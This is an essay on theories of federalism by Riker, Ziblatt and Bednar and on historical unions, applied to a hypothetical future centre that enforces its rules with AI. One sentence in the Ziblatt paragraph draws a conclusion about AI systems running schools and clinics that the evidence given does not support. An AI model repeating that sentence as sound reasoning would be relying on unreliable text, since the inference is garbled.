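The political scientist William Riker explained federations as bargains between ambitious politicians. According to Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of student notes on his 1975 survey, he argued that every successful federation begins with a significant threat or an opportunity for conquest that only a larger government can handle. He added that a federation should break up only when no such threat remains.

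The first claim fits four of the five cases fairly well. The threat from Persia brought the Delian League together. Maximilian needed money for wars against France and the Ottomans, and the Empire's members wanted peace and a court in return. The American founders feared Britain, Spain and further rebellions. Switzerland's neighbours had interfered in its affairs for decades, although merchants also wanted to end the tolls between cantons. Riker's theory doesn't cover the millets, because the Ottomans had conquered those communities.

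His claim about break-up fits the evidence less well. The United States split when it faced no serious foreign enemy, as he would expect, but the Holy Roman Empire collapsed when it faced the greatest threat in its history. Napoleon offered its princes land and titles, and they stood a good chance of being defeated if they stayed loyal to the Empire. A threat seems to unite communities only if they think they can beat it together.

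According to the student notes, Riker should also have asked whether a federation follows whenever his conditions hold. Many threatened states form an ordinary alliance instead. The notes also say that he expected no European federation without a significant threat, and that he was wrong because the European Union grew closer after the Soviet Union had gone. That is a little harsh, since the Union still has no army of its own. Riker made the same prediction about a world federation. A world union would have no foreign enemy, so on his theory it would need an internal danger, perhaps an engineered plague, that frightened rival governments at least as much as they frightened one another.

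Ziblatt (2004), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, doubts that bargains are enough to explain why some unions become federal. Prussia united Germany and Piedmont united Italy, both largely by force, but only Germany became federal. Ziblatt argues that Prussia could leave much of the governing to the German states because they had working parliaments and administrations. Most Italian states were too badly run for that, so Piedmont absorbed them. He finds the same pattern across Europe. Only three of 17 countries became federal when they adopted their first modern national constitution, and all three had regional parliaments, constitutions and administrations. Of the 14 that became unitary, only Denmark had regional parliaments. This evidence suggests that communities would risk their independence by letting a centre's AI systems run their schools, courts and clinics, even if they kept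 their weapons.

*Riker, William H* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2022) explains that Riker saw strong centralising forces in the American system from the beginning and parties as the only check on them. Party leaders who owe their careers to local supporters have a reason to protect local power. The 1850s suggest that parties also hold a union together. The Whigs collapsed over slavery, the Democrats split in 1860, and secession began within weeks of that year's election. An AI enforcer would have no local supporters and no career, so neither effect would apply to it.

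Riker ended his 1964 book by arguing that anyone who objected to racism in the United States should also object to federalism. The Center for the Study of Federalism says he took a milder view after the civil rights reforms. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, records that Riker ultimately dismissed federalism as a minor institution with little effect on policy. That view is hard to reconcile with the situation of a person who escaped from slavery in Kentucky to freedom in Ohio, and whom a federal commissioner could send back.

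### Bednar's overlapping safeguards

Unlike Riker, who relied on parties, the political scientist Jenna Bednar looks for several safeguards that work together. *Constituting the Robust Federation*, the opening chapter of her book *The Robust Federation* (2008), identifies the basic weakness of a union as each government's temptation to exploit it, as when a member pushes costs on to its neighbours.

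*The Safeguards of Federalism* (2008) analyses retaliation, the simplest safeguard. Retaliation does too much harm to the community that uses it to be useful against small offences. Suppose a community gains 2 units each time it pollutes a neighbour's river, and the neighbour would lose 5 by closing the border. The neighbour will probably put up with the pollution, and after 20 such offences the polluter has gained 40. If the neighbour does respond, each side may answer the other's threats with larger ones. The Delian League had little besides retaliation. An ally's main way to retaliate was to revolt, and Athens responded by besieging it.

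Other safeguards include courts, elections, parties and a say for members in central decisions. Bednar argues that none is enough alone, but that they can make up for one another's weaknesses. In Switzerland, for example, courts can't strike down federal statutes, but 50,000 citizens can demand a vote on a new federal law, and a constitutional amendment needs majorities of both voters and cantons.

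Adding safeguards has a drawback, which Bednar discusses in her chapter *Redundancy*. Some safeguards punish too rarely and others too often. Suppose three independent bodies each catch 60 per cent of the centre's abuses and wrongly object to 10 per cent of its legitimate acts. If any one of them can stop the centre, they will stop 94 per cent of abuses but also 27 per cent of legitimate acts. If at least two must agree, they will stop only 65 per cent of abuses but just 3 per cent of legitimate acts. A centre that hunts for plague weapons could hardly work under the first rule, but the second would let about a third of abuses through.

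The American Civil War is a hard case for the theory because the union had nearly every safeguard on the list. It had a Supreme Court, a Senate that represented the states, national parties and frequent elections, but all of them failed over slavery. In 1857, the Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, which made compromise harder. Bednar's paper *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* offers a partial explanation. It finds that politics deters the centre from overreaching in average conditions but fails to do so in more extreme ones, when politicians choose policies according to the risk to their own re-election. Safeguards that all depend on the same politicians and voters may fail together.

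This explanation can be made to fit any outcome, because we can say a union's safeguards complemented one another if it survived and didn't if it collapsed. A fair test would rate the safeguards of many unions before looking at which ones lasted.

A robust union can also be unjust. It can keep the boundary between centre and members exactly where its founders put it and still protect slavery for generations. Bednar makes a related point in the summary of a February 2026 talk, *The 'Double Security' of Democracy*, writing that federalism complements other safeguards but doesn't drive the American system towards democratic outcomes.

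### Why the past is a weak guide

Each of the five centres either exceeded its original limits or disappeared first. Even if we count all five as failures, they are weak evidence against a narrow centre. A design with a 45 per cent chance of success would fail five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since the American founders studied both the Greek leagues and the Holy Roman Empire.

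These unions also aren't a random sample, because historians write most about unions that lasted a long time or ended dramatically. If 90 of 100 past unions had a common court, and courts made no difference to survival, about 90 per cent of the survivors would still have had one, and somebody who studied only survivors might conclude that courts hold unions together. Ziblatt's comparison is more persuasive than most because it includes the countries that did not become federal. Filippov and colleagues warn that federalism has not been a notably successful form of government. Their examples include Czechoslovakia, which dissolved even though its conflicts were milder than those of some federations that survived, and Nigeria, where soldiers overthrew the first federal republic after little more than five years.

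No past centre had AI to enforce its rules, and this is probably the most serious difference. The Chamber Court had to ask neighbouring princes for troops, Washington had to borrow militias from governors, and a patriarch in Constantinople could hardly know what happened in a distant village. These centres stayed within their limits partly because they lacked the information and troops to exceed them. Madison's comparison of 30,000 soldiers with half a million citizens would not apply to a centre that can manufacture its soldiers.

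The cases are more useful as evidence of how people behave when a centre offers them power. Bavaria and Hanover took territory in return for enforcing the law. Slaveholders who wanted a weak federal government still asked it to catch people who had escaped slavery. The allies of Athens paid for the navy that later besieged them, because giving money was easier than serving in the fleet. AI would make it even easier for communities to leave the fighting to someone else.
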